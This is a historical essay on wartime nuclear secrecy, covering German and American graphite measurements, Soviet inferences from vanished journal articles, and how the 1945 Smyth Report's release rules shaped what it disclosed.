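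Heisenberg had therefore already been using the same number that the Americans kept secret. He had only assumed it, though, and a published measurement from Fermi would have carried great weight. But Heisenberg had also written in February 1940 that pure carbon would not be sufficient even at 3 millibarns, unless a better arrangement of the uranium helped, so he might have remained doubtful about carbon even after reading Fermi's paper.

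In January 1941, Walther Bothe and Peter Jensen in Heidelberg made the measurement that counted against graphite. They built a graphite sphere 110 centimeters across, put a neutron source in the middle and lowered it into a tank of water. Some neutrons left the graphite, slowed down in the water and drifted back in. Bothe and Jensen measured first with the sphere wrapped in cadmium, which blocks slow neutrons, and then without it. Comparing the two measurements let them isolate the neutrons that had come back and see how far they got before the graphite absorbed them. They expected a characteristic distance of 61 centimeters and found 36.

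To turn that distance, *ℓ*, into an absorption cross section *σₐ*, they needed to know how often carbon scatters neutrons without absorbing them:

*σₐ* = 1 / (3 *N*² *σₛ* *ℓ*²)

Here *N* is the number of carbon atoms in a cubic centimeter and *σₛ* is the scattering cross section. If the scattering value is too low, the calculated absorption is too high. Bothe and Jensen used a scattering value from the literature, 4 barns (4,000 millibarns), that was too low, and calculated an absorption cross section of 7.5 ± 1 millibarns for carbon. When Bothe published the experiment in 1944, he used 4.5 barns, which by itself reduces the result by a ninth. As Park and colleagues point out, the Americans also used an incorrect scattering value. Fermi's figure, the supposedly correct answer that Germany lacked, was therefore also unreliable and partly lucky.

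### The missing boron

The larger problem was impurities in the graphite. Boron absorbs neutrons so strongly that a few atoms of it per million atoms of carbon can make graphite unusable in a reactor. Bothe and Jensen knew that impurities could explain their bad result, so they burned 3.6 kilograms of the graphite and measured how many neutrons the remaining 3.3 grams of ash absorbed. If impurities were responsible for the shortfall, the ash should have absorbed about 25 percent, but it absorbed 7 percent. They concluded that most of the absorption came from carbon itself, and that even very pure carbon would hardly be suitable.

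The test could miss boron, because boron can escape as vapor while graphite burns. Wilhelm Hanle, a physicist who had been measuring impurities in carbon for the project, raised this possibility in April 1941. By March 1942 he had confirmed that Bothe's graphite contained boron.

Fermi had done the same ash test in New York about two weeks before Bothe, with the same kind of result. His ash absorbed less than half of what it should have, given the boron that the National Carbon Company had detected in the graphite. Szilard guessed that the boron was escaping during burning, but a physicist at National Carbon replied that such a loss would be small and wasn't worth investigating. In both countries, someone well qualified discounted another person's correct suspicion.

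EPJ's *Revisiting the failure of Germany's wartime nuclear program* (2025), the journal's summary of the research, describes the results of the two January tests as identically pessimistic. In February 1941, about ten months after learning Fermi's secret figure, Szilard wrote in a request for funds that beryllium and heavy water looked more promising than graphite. Since the figure did not keep Szilard confident in graphite, reading it in the *Physical Review* probably would not have settled the matter for Heisenberg.

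### Coke from Pennsylvania

A purer raw material made graphite usable for the American project. American manufacturers made graphite from petroleum coke, the solid residue of oil refining, and a small Pennsylvania firm called Speer had found an unusually pure local coke while trying to make better electrodes. Two physicists from the project visited the firm in the winter of 1941–42 and arranged for a batch of graphite. In May 1942 Fermi's group tested it and got a *k* of 0.995, just short of the 1 needed for a steady chain reaction. With still purer graphite from National Carbon, which the government had ordered to put this work ahead of everything else, Fermi's reactor in Chicago reached a chain reaction that December.

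Germany had no such supply of low-boron graphite. Its graphite was made from coal and contained more boron. Park and colleagues find that Bothe's samples, from the Siemens works in Berlin, had more boron than any graphite that Fermi considered in his experiments. Bothe was wrong to conclude that carbon itself was unsuitable for a reactor, but the graphite he tested was unsuitable.

The German army's review of the project, dated February 28, 1942, is the strongest documentary evidence against the older case. According to the review, the graphite had contained some boron, so the true absorption of carbon was probably lower than Bothe's value. The review still rejected graphite, on the grounds that making carbon any purer was practically impossible. German scientists had therefore worked out for themselves roughly what they would have learned from Fermi's paper, and it did not change the decision.

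Wartime shortages also weighed against graphite. Coke of every kind was scarce in Germany because steelmakers needed it. After the failure to take Moscow, the army would support the uranium work only if it promised a use in the foreseeable future. Using hundreds of tons of specially purified graphite for an experiment would have been very hard to justify. This is why Park and colleagues call the German choice a rational consequence of material constraints and wartime priorities.

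Some evidence suggests that Germany could have obtained purer graphite. As early as March 1940 Georg Joos, the Göttingen physicist who had alerted the education ministry the year before, found that carbon made from sugar was almost free of boron, and he proposed having a chemical firm produce a few kilograms. After the war a former director of the Siemens graphite works wrote to Heisenberg that his factory could have delivered purer graphite for scientific purposes at any time, if anybody had asked. Heisenberg blamed bureaucracy. Although the director had reason to defend his firm's reputation, and a reactor would have needed far more graphite than a laboratory, his letter suggests that the limit was less absolute than the army's reviewers believed.

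So a weaker version of Weart's and Quist's argument still holds. If Fermi's figure had appeared in the summer of 1940, Bothe would have had a strong reason in January 1941 to suspect his graphite rather than carbon in general. German industry might then have spent 1941 looking for a cleaner source, before the shortages were at their worst. It might have found one, or the project might have wasted a year trying to make pure carbon from sugar. That possibility matters, but it doesn't show that withholding the figure denied Germany a reactor.

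### Two other secrets, rediscovered

The withheld papers on reactors and plutonium are no better evidence that censorship held Germany back. As Weart says, Szilard's reactor calculations would have encouraged anyone who read them. But Weart also lists the groups that worked out independently, between June 1939 and February 1940, that a reactor was possible with a suitable moderator. They include Joliot's team, Heisenberg and several groups in the Soviet Union. Heisenberg's two reports to the army date from December 1939 and February 1940, so he finished at about the same time as Szilard.

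Turner's paper looks like a stronger case. Quist thinks that, had it been published, it might have led German scientists toward plutonium, which was in some ways easier to obtain than concentrated uranium-235. The new work on graphite doesn't affect this argument, because a reactor that uses heavy water instead of graphite can make plutonium just as well.

However, Turner's idea reached Germany by another route. In August 1941 the physicist Fritz Houtermans finished a paper on a reactor that would produce plutonium. According to *E. Amaldi, C. Dilworth, G.P.S. Occhialini on F.G. Houtermans* (2024), he relied entirely on published work, mainly a 1940 article by the Soviet physicists Yakov Zeldovich and Yulii Khariton. He guessed that plutonium would split as uranium-235 does, based on the theory of fission published by Bohr and the Princeton physicist John Wheeler. Houtermans did not tell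 Heisenberg what was in the paper, and no competent physicist read it until 1944.

Turner's silence may therefore have kept his idea from the Germans for about a year, since his paper would have been in German libraries during 1940. The delay might have been longer, because an article in the *Physical Review* would have found readers, which Houtermans's report did not. But the Germans never built a working reactor, and Turner's method was useless to them without one. The secret would have mattered a great deal if the war had lasted longer or the German project had been further along.

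### Flerov reads the journals

The silence also alerted Soviet intelligence to secret American research. *History of Classification and Declassification* (1996), an official American account from the Office of Nuclear and National Security Information, records that Soviet analysts reading American scientific publications in 1940 and 1941 noticed that articles on the atomic nucleus had dried up. They knew from earlier issues that Americans had been working on the subject and correctly concluded that the work had become secret. Prominent scientists had disappeared from the journals too, which made the gap easier to see.

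The best-known person to notice was Georgy Flerov, a young physicist who in 1940 had helped discover that uranium nuclei sometimes split on their own. After Germany invaded the Soviet Union in 1941, Soviet work on uranium stalled and Flerov joined the air force as an engineer, but he kept up with the journals when he could. The biographical article *Flerov, Georgii Nikolaevich* describes how he saw that foreign publications no longer carried their once regular papers on uranium, and concluded that other countries must be building a bomb.

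In 1941 and 1942 he wrote to his former supervisor Igor Kurchatov, to Sergei Kaftanov, who was responsible for science on the State Defense Committee, and finally to Stalin. He warned Stalin that if the West got the bomb first, "there will be no time to decide who was guilty" of abandoning the Soviet work.

The letters' effect is uncertain. Linda Hall Library's *Georgy Flyorov* (2026) says Stalin promptly set up a bomb program in response, but National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Georgy Flerov* says it is unclear whether Stalin ever saw the letter. Kaftanov, who was in a position to know, recalled Flerov's letters as one of the essential factors in the government's decision. However, he published his recollections in 1985, more than forty years later, and a Russian historian has since complained that distorted versions of the letters were in circulation. Stalin approved an order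 to resume uranium research on September 28, 1942. By then Soviet spies were also reporting on the British and American work, so Flerov's inference was probably one of several influences on the decision.

Breit's committee could not easily have prevented this. It did let harmless papers through, but to disguise the gap in the journals convincingly, the same well-known scientists would have had to keep publishing plausible work on the same subject while spending their days on something else. Flerov could not learn from the gap which moderator the Americans used or that Turner had predicted plutonium. He could infer only that they thought fission worth hiding, but that was what a government at war needed to know when deciding whether to spend anything on uranium at all.

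### Was Szilard right to try?

In 2015 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies risks from advanced AI, published Katja Grace's study of Szilard. MIRI wanted to know whether he had really foreseen a dangerous technology years ahead and done something useful about it. MIRI's *New report*, which summarizes her conclusions, rates his secrecy campaign as more successful than his patent. The campaign probably slowed the German project "in expectation," meaning on average across the ways events might have gone. But it may have made little difference in practice, because the German program fell far behind the American one for unrelated reasons.

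Park and colleagues strengthen the second half of that judgment. The carbon figure was the secret most likely to have changed something in Germany, but they offer an explanation unrelated to the censorship, impure graphite. The first half holds up fairly well. In April 1940 Szilard could not have known what kind of coke German factories used or how the war would go. He was asking a few colleagues to delay their papers to avoid a small chance of helping Hitler get a bomb, which was reasonable given what he knew. Flerov's letters count against the censorship, and MIRI's list of conclusions omits them.

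The campaign may have mattered more for the secrecy institutions it led to than for the research it hid. In Grace's *Interview with Alex Wellerstein*, the historian calls self-censorship Szilard's most important contribution, because it got physicists thinking concretely about secrecy and led to institutions that outlived the emergency. Individuals held back papers first, then journals did. From the summer of 1940, a civilian government body, the National Defense Research Committee, ran its own system, under which each person learned only what their task required. Quist traces this rule to the scientists who led the committee, who wanted to convince the armed services that academics could keep a secret. The army later took over the system and tightened it. Wellerstein says that the people who built the early versions considered them temporary, and that even the military planners expected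 most of the secrecy to end soon after the war.

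## How was it decided what the Smyth Report could say?

Under the army's version of these rules, some of the research groups that Henry DeWolf Smyth worked with could not legally communicate with one another. Smyth, who chaired Princeton's physics department, joked that he was therefore not allowed to talk to himself, as Graham (2025) recounts in *How the First Historian of the A-Bomb Achieved a Misinformation Coup*. Smyth wrote the official account of the whole Manhattan Project, which the government published on August 12, 1945, three days after the bombing of Nagasaki.

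In his 1962 article *Publication of the "Smyth Report"*, Smyth recalled discussing the idea of a report in the fall of 1943 with Arthur Compton, who ran the plutonium research in Chicago. Shortly afterward he discussed it with James Conant, the president of Harvard and one of the project's senior administrators. In March 1944 Conant exchanged letters about it with Vannevar Bush, the head of the government's wartime research office. Wellerstein (2017), in *The Smyth Report*, finds in those letters the motives that later shaped the report. Smyth dated his assignment to March 1944 as well. Graham puts it in early 1945, but Smyth was already sending out drafts by then.

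The Smyth Report was part of a larger publicity plan. Officials expected a gap between the first use of the bomb and any law to govern it, and they wanted to decide beforehand what to tell the public in the meantime. An AT&T vice president wrote President Truman's announcement, and William Laurence of the *New York Times* wrote articles that other newspapers could use as sources or copy. According to *Smyth and Tolman Committee Reports*, a history page from the US Energy Department's technical information office (OSTI), officials thought that releasing selected information would make the rest easier to keep secret. But Smyth wrote the whole report without knowing whether it would be published.

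### Two reasons to publish

In the preface to *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes*, the book edition of the report, Smyth (1945) gave the scientists' reason for it: citizens are ultimately responsible for national policy and "can discharge such responsibilities wisely only if they are informed." He didn't expect the average citizen to understand how a bomb worked, so he wrote for engineers and scientists, who could explain it to everyone else. Wellerstein says this was also why Bush and Conant had proposed the report.

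The public would start with almost no knowledge of the bomb project. Roosevelt had demanded "absolute secrecy" in 1942, and the project's leaders applied this to Congress too. Wellerstein's *Documents from Restricted Data* describes a letter that Representative Albert Engel sent to Secretary of War Henry Stimson in February 1945. Engel threatened to attack the project's budget and air the rumors he had heard unless someone told him what the money was for. Stimson refused, and Engel eventually gave in. Most legislators would therefore learn what they had funded at the same time as the public.

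General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, had a different reason. About 500,000 people had worked on the bomb, and many of them would want to talk once it was public knowledge. An official account would spare them from guessing what was safe to mention, because they could discuss anything in it and treat everything else as secret. Groves had learned at Hanford that releasing some information could help keep the rest secret. He had tried to stop the local press from printing anything about the plutonium plant there, but reporters who were told nothing dug up a good deal by themselves, while a small official story tended to satisfy them.

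He set out this position in the foreword, which the Nuclear Museum's *Smyth Report* reprints. He wrote that military security prevented anyone from telling the full story yet. He told readers not to ask for more, and warned that anyone who disclosed or obtained further information without permission faced severe penalties under the Espionage Act.

Smyth later found it curious that two opposite lines of reasoning, one for informing citizens and one for protecting secrets, had led to the same conclusion. They agreed only on whether to publish, not on what the report should contain. Citizens need the facts that bear on the decisions ahead of them, while a security officer mostly needs a boundary between public and secret information that half a million people can recognize, even if it is in an odd place.

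### Writing first, cutting later

Smyth originally meant to ignore secrecy while he wrote and concentrate on getting the history right. The people who had done the work would then correct his draft. After that, someone would decide what to remove. Two of his letters to J. Robert Oppenheimer, the director of Los Alamos, show how this plan worked out, and Wellerstein (2012) prints long extracts from both in *Los Alamos and the Smyth Report*.

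On February 1, 1945, Smyth sent Oppenheimer a draft of the Los Alamos chapter. Contrary to his plan, he had left out nearly all the numerical constants, measured values such as how strongly a material absorbs neutrons. He didn't think they would add much, and including them might mean rewriting the whole document before publication. Oppenheimer was too busy to reply.

By April 6, Smyth had met with Groves and Conant and had a list of changes:

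- He would remove everything about ordnance, the work of turning fissile material into a weapon, except a general statement of the problem. This took out implosion, the method used in the Nagasaki bomb.
- The nuclear physics could stay.
- Groves wanted to cut the metallurgy and much of the chemistry, because an average scientist could hardly do such work without supplies he had no way to get.
- Groves and Conant wanted more people mentioned by name.

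Groves cut the chemistry to protect what had been hard to learn. If outsiders could not easily repeat an experiment, publishing its result would give them something they could not get for themselves. Smyth admitted that he was "not entirely clear" how to apply this test, but he guessed that it ruled out the metallurgy of plutonium and at least some of the chemistry.

The request for names was also about security. Groves was afraid that scientists and contractors who felt overlooked would reveal secrets when they claimed credit after the war. Acknowledging them in the report was easy and gave them less reason to talk.

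The review also removed criticism of the people in charge, which is harder to justify than removing technical secrets. Smyth had included a critical comment on the choice of site for Los Alamos, and similar comments in other chapters. He expected the reviewers to delete them, but wanted the original draft to record that people had held such opinions. Nobody now seems to know what the Los Alamos complaint was. Wellerstein suggests it may only have been that the laboratory was in the middle of nowhere, and it is difficult to see how that would have helped a foreign bomb project.

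Oppenheimer finally answered on April 14 with a long list of corrections. Almost all of them concerned passages that the censors later removed anyway.

### The release rules

The earliest written version of the rules that Wellerstein has found is in a letter from Groves to Smyth dated May 21, 1945, though the April letter shows similar thinking. Accounts differ on who wrote them. Quist, in *Declassification of Atomic-Energy Information*, credits Smyth and Richard Tolman, a physicist who advised Groves, and says Conant approved them. Groves told a Senate committee in 1946 that he had drawn them up himself after consulting Bush, Conant, Tolman and others.

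The rules set three conditions, and a fact could meet each of them in either of two ways:

- **I.** (A) The fact is important to a reasonable understanding of the project as a whole, or (B) it is of true scientific interest and likely to help scientists in the United States.
- **II.** (A) Competent scientists generally know it already, or (B) they could deduce or guess it from what is known, once they also know that the project succeeded.
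- **III.** (A) It has no real bearing on the production of atomic bombs, or (B) a small group of competent scientists could discover it within a year in a well-equipped college laboratory. The group could have 15 members, at most five of them senior.

Smyth also had to leave out how to construct an actual bomb.

Condition I is about the value of publishing, while II and III are about how much a rival would gain. But the original text joins I to II with "and" and II to III with "or", so it is unclear how many conditions a fact had to meet. Quist takes it to mean all three:

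I and II and III

The wording also allows a looser reading, under which a fact had to be worth publishing and then pass either of the other two tests:

I and (II or III)

Logicians normally let "and" bind more tightly than "or". That would give "(I and II) or III", which would allow any harmless fact, even an uninteresting one. Some examples show how much the choice of reading affects what could be disclosed.

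| Fact | I | II | III | All three required | I plus either |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutrons split uranium-235, which releases more neutrons | Yes | Yes | Yes | In | In |
| Oppenheimer directed Los Alamos | Yes | No | Yes | Out | In |
| The measured neutron absorption of carbon | Yes | Doubtful | Yes | Doubtful | In |
| A full-scale plant had produced plutonium | Yes | Probably | No | Out | In |
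| What the filters in the Oak Ridge uranium plant were made of | No | No | No | Out | Out |

Basic physics qualified for release under either reading. Smyth pointed out in 1962 that scientists knew the principles before the American project began, including those behind each method later used to separate uranium.

The second row counts against Quist's reading. No physicist could have deduced who directed Los Alamos, so the name fails condition II, yet the published report gives it. Two of the thirteen chapters are administrative history, and much of their content would also fail condition II. Smyth also described plutonium production, although a college laboratory couldn't have built a plutonium plant and the plant's success plainly had a bearing on bombs. He and Tolman therefore either used the looser reading or applied the strict one only to some technical facts. The missing constants don't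 settle the question, because Smyth had left them out before anyone wrote the rules down.

Condition II(B) has a weakness on either reading, because it treats a fact that scientists could guess as one they already have. Official confirmation is more useful than a guess like Heisenberg's untested figure for carbon. On July 31, when the text was essentially finished, someone changed "can be deduced" to "will surely be deduced," which Wellerstein considers a very slight change. The new wording looks stricter, but it doesn't address the problem of confirmation.

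Condition III(B), which was unusually precise for a secrecy rule, allowed Smyth to publish a fact relevant to bombs if finding it independently would take no more than 15 person-years of work. The limit applied to each fact separately, and nothing in the rules limited the total work a rival could save by reading the whole book. If the book contained twenty facts that each took 15 person-years to find, a rival without it would need 15 scientists for twenty years, or 300 scientists for one year, to find them all.

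### From Tolman to Truman

Tolman checked paragraph by paragraph that the rules justified everything in the final draft. Other project leaders, including Oppenheimer and Ernest Lawrence, then read it. Condition III(B) allowed information that would save a small laboratory up to a year, and the reviewers knew that foreign governments would find the report useful. OSTI therefore overstates how strict the standard was when it says the reviews were meant to ensure that the report contained nothing that would help anyone trying to build a nuclear weapon.

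Under the Quebec Agreement of 1943, the United States needed Britain's consent to publish. At a meeting in Stimson's office on August 2, four days before the bombing of Hiroshima, members of the British delegation strongly resisted publication. James Chadwick, who led the British scientists on the project, was worried at first but changed his mind. According to Quist, he concluded that publication might be necessary to protect "the really essential facts of the project." He estimated that the report would save a foreign government no more than three months.

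Chadwick's estimate covered the report as a whole, but the release rules did not. He agreed for the same reason as Groves, that some disclosure would help keep the rest secret. The argument about informed citizens doesn't seem to have persuaded him.

The final decision had to wait until Truman returned from the Potsdam conference. On the morning of August 9, about twelve hours after the bomb fell on Nagasaki, Bush, Conant, Groves, Stimson and others went to the White House and gave him the arguments for and against releasing the report. Bush recalled, in an account quoted by Wellerstein, that Truman stared at the ceiling and said he regretted having to make such decisions. Then he told them to release it and ended the meeting.

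Truman gave a simpler reason in his diary, which was to stop rumors. According to the Truman Library (1945) transcript, he ordered a release for Sunday "because so many fake scientists were telling crazy tales about it." (The entry is headed August 10 but combines events from several days.) He wrote nothing in the entry about democratic debate or what former employees might say.

One of those tales did affect the text. On August 8 the *New York Times* had carried a false claim that Hiroshima would remain radioactive for seventy years. When journalists received the report on August 11, it came with a few new sentences explaining that the bomb had exploded high in the air, so most of its radioactivity would not settle on the ground. These sentences were added to reassure people, whereas the release rules were about what to leave out.

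The report was supposed to be called *Atomic Bombs*, but those words were too revealing to print on copies prepared before Hiroshima. Officials planned to add them at the last moment with a red rubber stamp, but in the rush they forgot to do so on nearly every copy. Those copies had only a long subtitle beginning "A General Account of the Development of Methods," and people called it the Smyth Report instead.

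### A book about physics

The rules favored the information outsiders could most easily discover, which in 1945 was physics. By Wellerstein's count, the report has just two paragraphs on Hanford, which had taken about a fifth of the project's resources. The Los Alamos chapter briefly covers the laboratory's organization and the most basic principles of a bomb, and hardly goes beyond April 1943, more than two years before the first test.

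Even the more technical chapters reveal less than they seem to. The chapter on gaseous diffusion, a method of separating uranium isotopes by pushing uranium through fine barriers as a gas, includes calculations that a nonspecialist could mistake for a detailed account. But it does not explain how to make the barriers, and it only hints at how badly the gas corrodes the equipment. Smyth gave the barriers as an example of a major secret the report had kept. His other example was xenon's unexpected absorption of neutrons, which very nearly stopped the Hanford plant from operating. He argued that such facts were enormously valuable to bomb builders but contributed little to a general understanding of the project.

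This is convincing for any one technical fact, but less so for the industrial work as a whole. A reader judging how soon another country might build a bomb needed to know what kind of industry it required, which the report covered in the least detail. Cutting this material protected real secrets but made the report less useful for the policy debate Smyth hoped it would inform.

The Smyth Report also left out many people. In August 1944, about 20 percent of Los Alamos personnel worked in the physics divisions, compared with 22 percent in chemistry and 28 percent in engineering and ordnance. For years after the report was published, Smyth received angry letters, especially from chemists and metallurgists, complaining that he had left them out.

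The historian Rebecca Press Schwartz, whose 2008 dissertation was the first serious study of the report, gives two reasons for its emphasis on physics. The censors thought basic physics was less likely to reveal critical secrets than chemistry or engineering, and Smyth had a physicist's sense of what counted as interesting science. The April letter is direct evidence for the security explanation, because it shows Groves and Conant removing chemistry and ordnance work that Smyth had included. The influence of professional taste is harder to document, but Wellerstein thinks other readers of the dissertation have underestimated it. Physicists dominated the project's leadership and also edited the report. Even Conant, a chemist, and Bush, an electrical engineer, thought of the bomb as essentially a physics problem.

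The historian of science Jimena Canales has proposed another motive, that officials played down chemistry to keep the public from associating the bomb with poison gas. Wellerstein replies that no document connects this concern to the report, and that officials became alarmed about radiation sickness only after Smyth had finished the report.

Graham goes further and calls the report a misinformation campaign that made it harder for other countries to build a bomb. Frank von Hippel, a physicist at Princeton, objected in a published reply that the report was accurate and that its purpose was to show where the lines of secrecy lay. He is right that leaving things out is different from lying. Smyth warned readers in his preface that secrecy had affected "the detailed content and general emphasis." But he couldn't show them where the gaps were, because a rival could have learned from a marked gap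 where to look, just as Flerov had from the missing uranium papers. A careful reader in 1945 could therefore know that the account was lopsided, but not in which direction.

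## What did the Smyth Report give the public, and what did it give the Soviet Union?

The army's first printing of the report was about 1,000 copies, according to Wellerstein, or 6,000, according to a collector's letter responding to Graham. The collector got his figure from Arnold Kramish, an American physicist who studied the report's editions. Most readers bought the Princeton University Press edition, published on September 15, 1945. Its first printing of 60,000 sold out that day, and it topped the bestseller lists. Translations appeared in French, German, Italian, Japanese, Spanish, Russian and other languages. Smyth earned nothing from the book and paid a $2 copyright fee so that anyone could reproduce the whole text.

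Many of those buyers probably didn't get far into the chapters on isotope separation. Scientists explained the book to them, as Smyth had intended, but many of the scientists were also advocating positions of their own.

### McMahon questions Groves

From the fall of 1945 to the summer of 1946, while Congress was writing a law to govern atomic energy, scientists who had worked on the bomb lobbied against permanent secrecy for nuclear research. *A tale of openness and secrecy* (Wellerstein, 2012) describes their position as being that there was "no secret to be kept." They argued that Soviet physicists could discover the same facts of nature, so secrecy would slow them only slightly, and that it would do great harm to American science. The Smyth Report supported this argument. In a statement in Time's *International Heads Up*, a group of project scientists in Chicago pointed out that the government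 had already published "the most essential secret" by describing the path development had to follow.

The report also helped senators challenge official testimony. In November 1945, Groves estimated before the Senate Special Committee on Atomic Energy (1945) that other nations would need about two years to catch up on the fundamental science. The chairman, Brien McMahon, said he had understood that the Smyth Report contained the fundamental science. Groves replied that it gave only what "was known or could be easily deduced," close to the wording of his own release rules. When pressed on what "fundamental" meant, he conceded that by McMahon's definition other countries had known the fundamental science since 1939.

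McMahon then asked Groves how long another nation would need to build a bomb, the forecast that mattered most for the law. Groves thought it would take 15 to 20 years in complete secrecy, or five to seven with a great deal of help from the United States, Britain and Switzerland. McMahon got him to agree that this was a guess. Only nine months earlier, Representative Engel had been unable to find out what the project's money was for. The Smyth Report partly explains why Congress could now question the project more closely, but the committee also had its own physicist as an adviser, and Groves had shown senators around the plants in Tennessee.

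The scientists did not get the law they wanted, even though the questions had improved. Time reported that public opinion was stridently against giving up the American lead, and Congress later made secrecy the default.

### What readers could not judge

Smyth dated his preface July 1, 1945, two weeks before the first test. His chapters cover the physics, the production of uranium-235 and plutonium, the administration of the project and the work on the bomb. No chapter is devoted to the bomb's effects on people or whether the United States should use it.

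In June, some of the project's own scientists sent the Secretary of War the *Franck Report* (1945), which argued that nobody could plan the future of nuclear research without discussing politics and advised against an unannounced attack on Japan. Someone who read only Smyth in September would have learned how the factories separated uranium, but not that people inside the project had opposed the way the government used the bomb.

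Smyth wrote his report before the bombs were dropped, so he could not describe the injuries they caused. The Princeton edition came out five weeks after Nagasaki with only minor additions, and readers who wanted to know about radiation had to rely on officials. Groves told the senators that radiation had harmed nobody except at the moment of the explosion, and that casualties from it were "relatively small." He also said that doctors considered it "a very pleasant way to die." In fact, many people who survived the blast had died of radiation sickness over the following weeks. McMahon remarked on how often the War Department repeated that radioactivity had done no harm, but he found nothing in the Smyth Report that he could use to check the claim.

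The Smyth Report also didn't reveal how many bombs existed. Officials kept that number even from Congress, as the historian Barton Bernstein notes in a symposium by Schweber, Wellerstein and colleagues (2011), *Contingencies of the early nuclear arms race*. McMahon later complained that legislators couldn't sensibly decide on a military budget without knowing it. The public did get one production figure in 1945, but it came from Niels Bohr, who told the press how much uranium-235 the United States was making each day.

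### Nine scientists in Philadelphia

In the fall of 1945, five faculty members and four graduate students at the University of Pennsylvania set out to show how much readers could work out with the Smyth Report's help. They gave one another seminars on how the bomb worked, drawing on the report and prewar papers and trying to reason further where the report stopped. They had spent the war on radar and had no connection to the Manhattan Project, so they were under no obligation to keep its secrets. None of them was an expert on the subject they presented. Margaret Lewis, who covered the new elements heavier than uranium, was an astronomer by training.

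By early 1946 their notes had become a book, *Nuclear Fission and Atomic Energy*. The head of their department wrote in the introduction that a physicist of any nationality could have learned everything in it from the Smyth Report and the recent literature. One chapter discussed implosion, which Groves had kept out of the report.

After two reviewers warned the publisher that parts of the manuscript might be secret, the group held a press conference to denounce censorship. It then sent the manuscript to the War Department and asked for confirmation that it was free to publish. The army's new Declassification Office had never dealt with work by outsiders, and it sent the difficult chapters to Los Alamos. The new director there, Norris Bradbury, saw that the army could ask the group to drop the whole subject of how to assemble a bomb, but that a more specific request would reveal which of the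 group's guesses were right. He urged the War Department to say only that the book did not involve its work.

Groves overruled this advice. In July 1946 William Hutchinson, who ran the Declassification Office, went to Philadelphia and accused the physicists of having seen secret reports. He argued that they could not otherwise have known the word "implosion" or the rate at which the United States was producing plutonium. William Stephens, who led the group, answered that the word was in the dictionary and that the rate came from Bohr, in the *New York Times*. The physicists agreed to drop the section if Groves would write a letter saying they were under no suspicion. They dropped it, but Groves never sent the letter.

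The Atomic Energy Commission, the civilian agency that took over from the army in 1947, reopened the case. By then 30 or 40 copies of the manuscript and notes were circulating, and an FBI agent suggested that Stephens list from memory who had them. The book appeared in late 1948, with the chapter on bomb physics ending abruptly, and hardly anyone noticed.

The group may have had some help. William Parsons, a naval officer who had flown on the Hiroshima mission, suspected them of trying out their guesses on friends from Los Alamos and watching the reactions. Wellerstein doubts that their reasoning went very deep once they had the general idea, and the group admitted that important calculations depended on precise measurements they did not have. Their book is therefore decent evidence that outsiders could work out a concept the censors had removed, but it does little to show that they could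 have built anything with it.

### The Russian edition

The Soviet translation was faithful, careful and widely available. *Time* reported in 1946 that Russians could get 30,000 copies. Aleksandr Solzhenitsyn, then a prisoner, had a copy for two nights in a labor camp. In *The Gulag Archipelago*, which historians treat with some caution, he recalls explaining the report soon afterward to about ten cellmates in a Moscow prison. The biologist Nikolai Timofeev-Ressovsky, who had been in prison for a year and knew nothing of the bomb, filled in some of what Solzhenitsyn had forgotten or misunderstood. A scientist from a neighboring field could evidently follow the argument even secondhand.

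Kramish examined the Russian edition in 1948 and found signs that its editors had compared more than one American version. The clearest was a sentence about reactor poisoning, which happens when substances left behind by fission absorb neutrons. This lowers *k* and can stop the chain reaction. The army's August printing disclosed that an unforeseen effect of this kind had nearly kept the Hanford reactors from running. Groves had considered this a borderline secret but let it through. Someone then cut the sentence from the Princeton edition. The Russian edition, which named Princeton's as its main source, included it word for word.

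Kramish concluded that at least one technically trained person in the Soviet Union had studied the report in great detail, and that the United States should assume the information was compromised. He was surely right about the second point, but the sentence alone is weaker evidence for the first. One of Wellerstein's readers later found the sentence in the 1945 British edition and a 1947 American government reprint, so the translators did not need one of the scarce August copies. They might also have started from an early text and revised it against Princeton's without noticing the deletion, although they did notice other differences, which makes this less likely.

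Removing the sentence may have done more harm than leaving it in. An engineer reading the August text alone had little reason to single it out. Suppose that one sentence in 100 is valuable to someone building a reactor, and that a censor cuts half of the valuable sentences but only one in 1,000 of the others. Any given sentence then has a 1 percent chance of being valuable. Once a reader compares the editions and sees that it is gone, the chance becomes

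(0.01 × 0.5) / (0.01 × 0.5 + 0.99 × 0.001) ≈ 0.83

The numbers are invented, but the chance rises sharply whenever censors cut valuable text much more often than harmless text. If the editors had also dropped one harmless sentence in 20, the chance would have risen only to about 9 percent, though the book would have been worse. Most of the Princeton edition's other changes were cosmetic, such as giving scientists' full names instead of initials, and did little to hide a missing sentence.

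This is the same problem Bradbury had with the Philadelphia manuscript. In both cases the censor knew which statements were important and could hardly act on that knowledge without revealing it. The Princeton deletion also came too late to recall the August copies, so it could still protect only the identity of the poison, xenon.

### The road and the details

Groves worried about releasing details, but he was willing to publish which methods of producing fissile material had worked, and roughly how, because he thought anyone could soon learn this from newspapers. His critics thought that which methods had worked was a more important secret than the details. Szilard complained that Smyth had plainly marked out "the road along which any other nations will have to travel." The Chicago scientists argued that a trained staff could follow any of the methods in the report and work out the details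 step by step. They expected other countries to have bombs in two to five years.

Some of what the critics blamed the report for revealing was already public. The bombing of Hiroshima, six days before the report came out, had shown every government that an atomic bomb worked and that an airplane could carry one. It had revealed what the Chicago scientists called "the greatest secret" about the bomb, the fact that it was possible. American officials had also announced that the project cost about $2 billion.

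The Smyth Report revealed how the United States had made its fissile material, which the bombing of Hiroshima had not. The chapter titles alone name plutonium, gaseous diffusion and electromagnetic separation, and the text confirmed that the United States had used all three routes on an industrial scale. This was useful to the Soviet Union, which was about to spend a large part of its budget on one of them.

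Groves was probably right that newspapers would have revealed the overall picture in time, even without the Smyth Report. Half a million people had worked on the project, and Bohr was already giving reporters production figures. But reporters would have published several conflicting accounts, and a foreign government would have had to decide which to trust. Groves gave too little weight to how much easier it was to trust an official history.

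Groves had good evidence that the details were hard. DuPont, which built Hanford, used more than 10,000 subcontractors, and Groves told the senators that at least half of their products required special know-how, some of which had taken more than 18 months to learn. Single units of the electromagnetic plant at Oak Ridge worked long before the whole plant did. He compared the pilot plant for Hanford to the headline of a three-column newspaper story without the story itself. He said the "real secret" lay in preparing the material rather than in the work at Los Alamos.

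However, Groves undercut this argument when Senator Arthur Vandenberg asked how long he would need to produce a bomb if he started with only experience and knowledge. Groves said about two years, with full authority and no interference, compared with almost three the first time. By that estimate, everything his organization had learned, including both the overall picture and the details, would save a country with American industry about one year. His forecast that a rival would need 15 to 20 years therefore depended much more on his opinion of foreign industry than on the secrets he was guarding.

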